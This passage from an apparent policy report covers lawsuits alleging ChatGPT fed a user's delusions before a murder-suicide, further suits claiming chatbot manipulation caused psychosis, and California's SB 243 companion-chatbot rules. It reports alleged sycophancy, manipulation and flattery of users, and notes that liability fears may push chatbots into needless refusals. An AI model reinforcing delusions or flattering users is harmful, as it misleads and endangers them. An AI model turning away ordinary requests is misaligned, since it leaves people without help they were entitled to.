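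In another case, the same conversations led to two kinds of claim. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates sued OpenAI, his in federal court and hers in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including the belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI argued that the federal case should not proceed alongside the California one. Judge Richard Seeborg let it continue on 13 April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). He reasoned that whether the chatbot encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's. In this report's terms, his estate alleges a rewarded failure and hers a third-party failure.

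Seeborg's ruling allowed both cases to proceed but did not address whether OpenAI was liable. The state court has combined the Adams case with about a dozen others against the company. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that the other two claim months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. These are allegations, and it may be difficult to prove that a chatbot caused a death or an illness. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

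Legislators can remove some of this uncertainty by stating in advance what a company must do. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as chatbots that give humanlike answers and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must tell people they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

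The fixed minimum makes it worthwhile to sue over some harms that would otherwise be too small. But SB 243 doesn't forbid a chatbot from agreeing with a user who is wrong. A company can display every required notice and refer every suicidal user to a helpline while its chatbot still calls the founder's plan exceptional.

Narayanan and Kapoor would have little reason to object to such measures. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026, they oppose what they call extraordinary interventions, which tend to act on harms that haven't happened yet, restrict people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal process of government. A lawsuit over a death does none of these things, and SB 243 went through the normal legislative process. Compulsory audits before release come closer to acting on harms that haven't happened yet, though less so now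 that the harms of sycophancy have been documented. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept liability, audits and labels as standard ways to make companies bear the costs of unsafe products.

Liability can also make chatbots too cautious. A company that fears lawsuits may have its chatbot refuse to discuss grief or respond to every worry with a helpline number, and users would notice and dislike that. Legal pressure is also uneven. Deaths and psychoses reach court because they justify a lawyer's time, but hardly anyone will sue over an apology that never came or a business plan that the chatbot overpraised. A company can therefore greatly reduce its legal risk by training its chatbot to recognise a crisis while leaving its everyday flattery alone.
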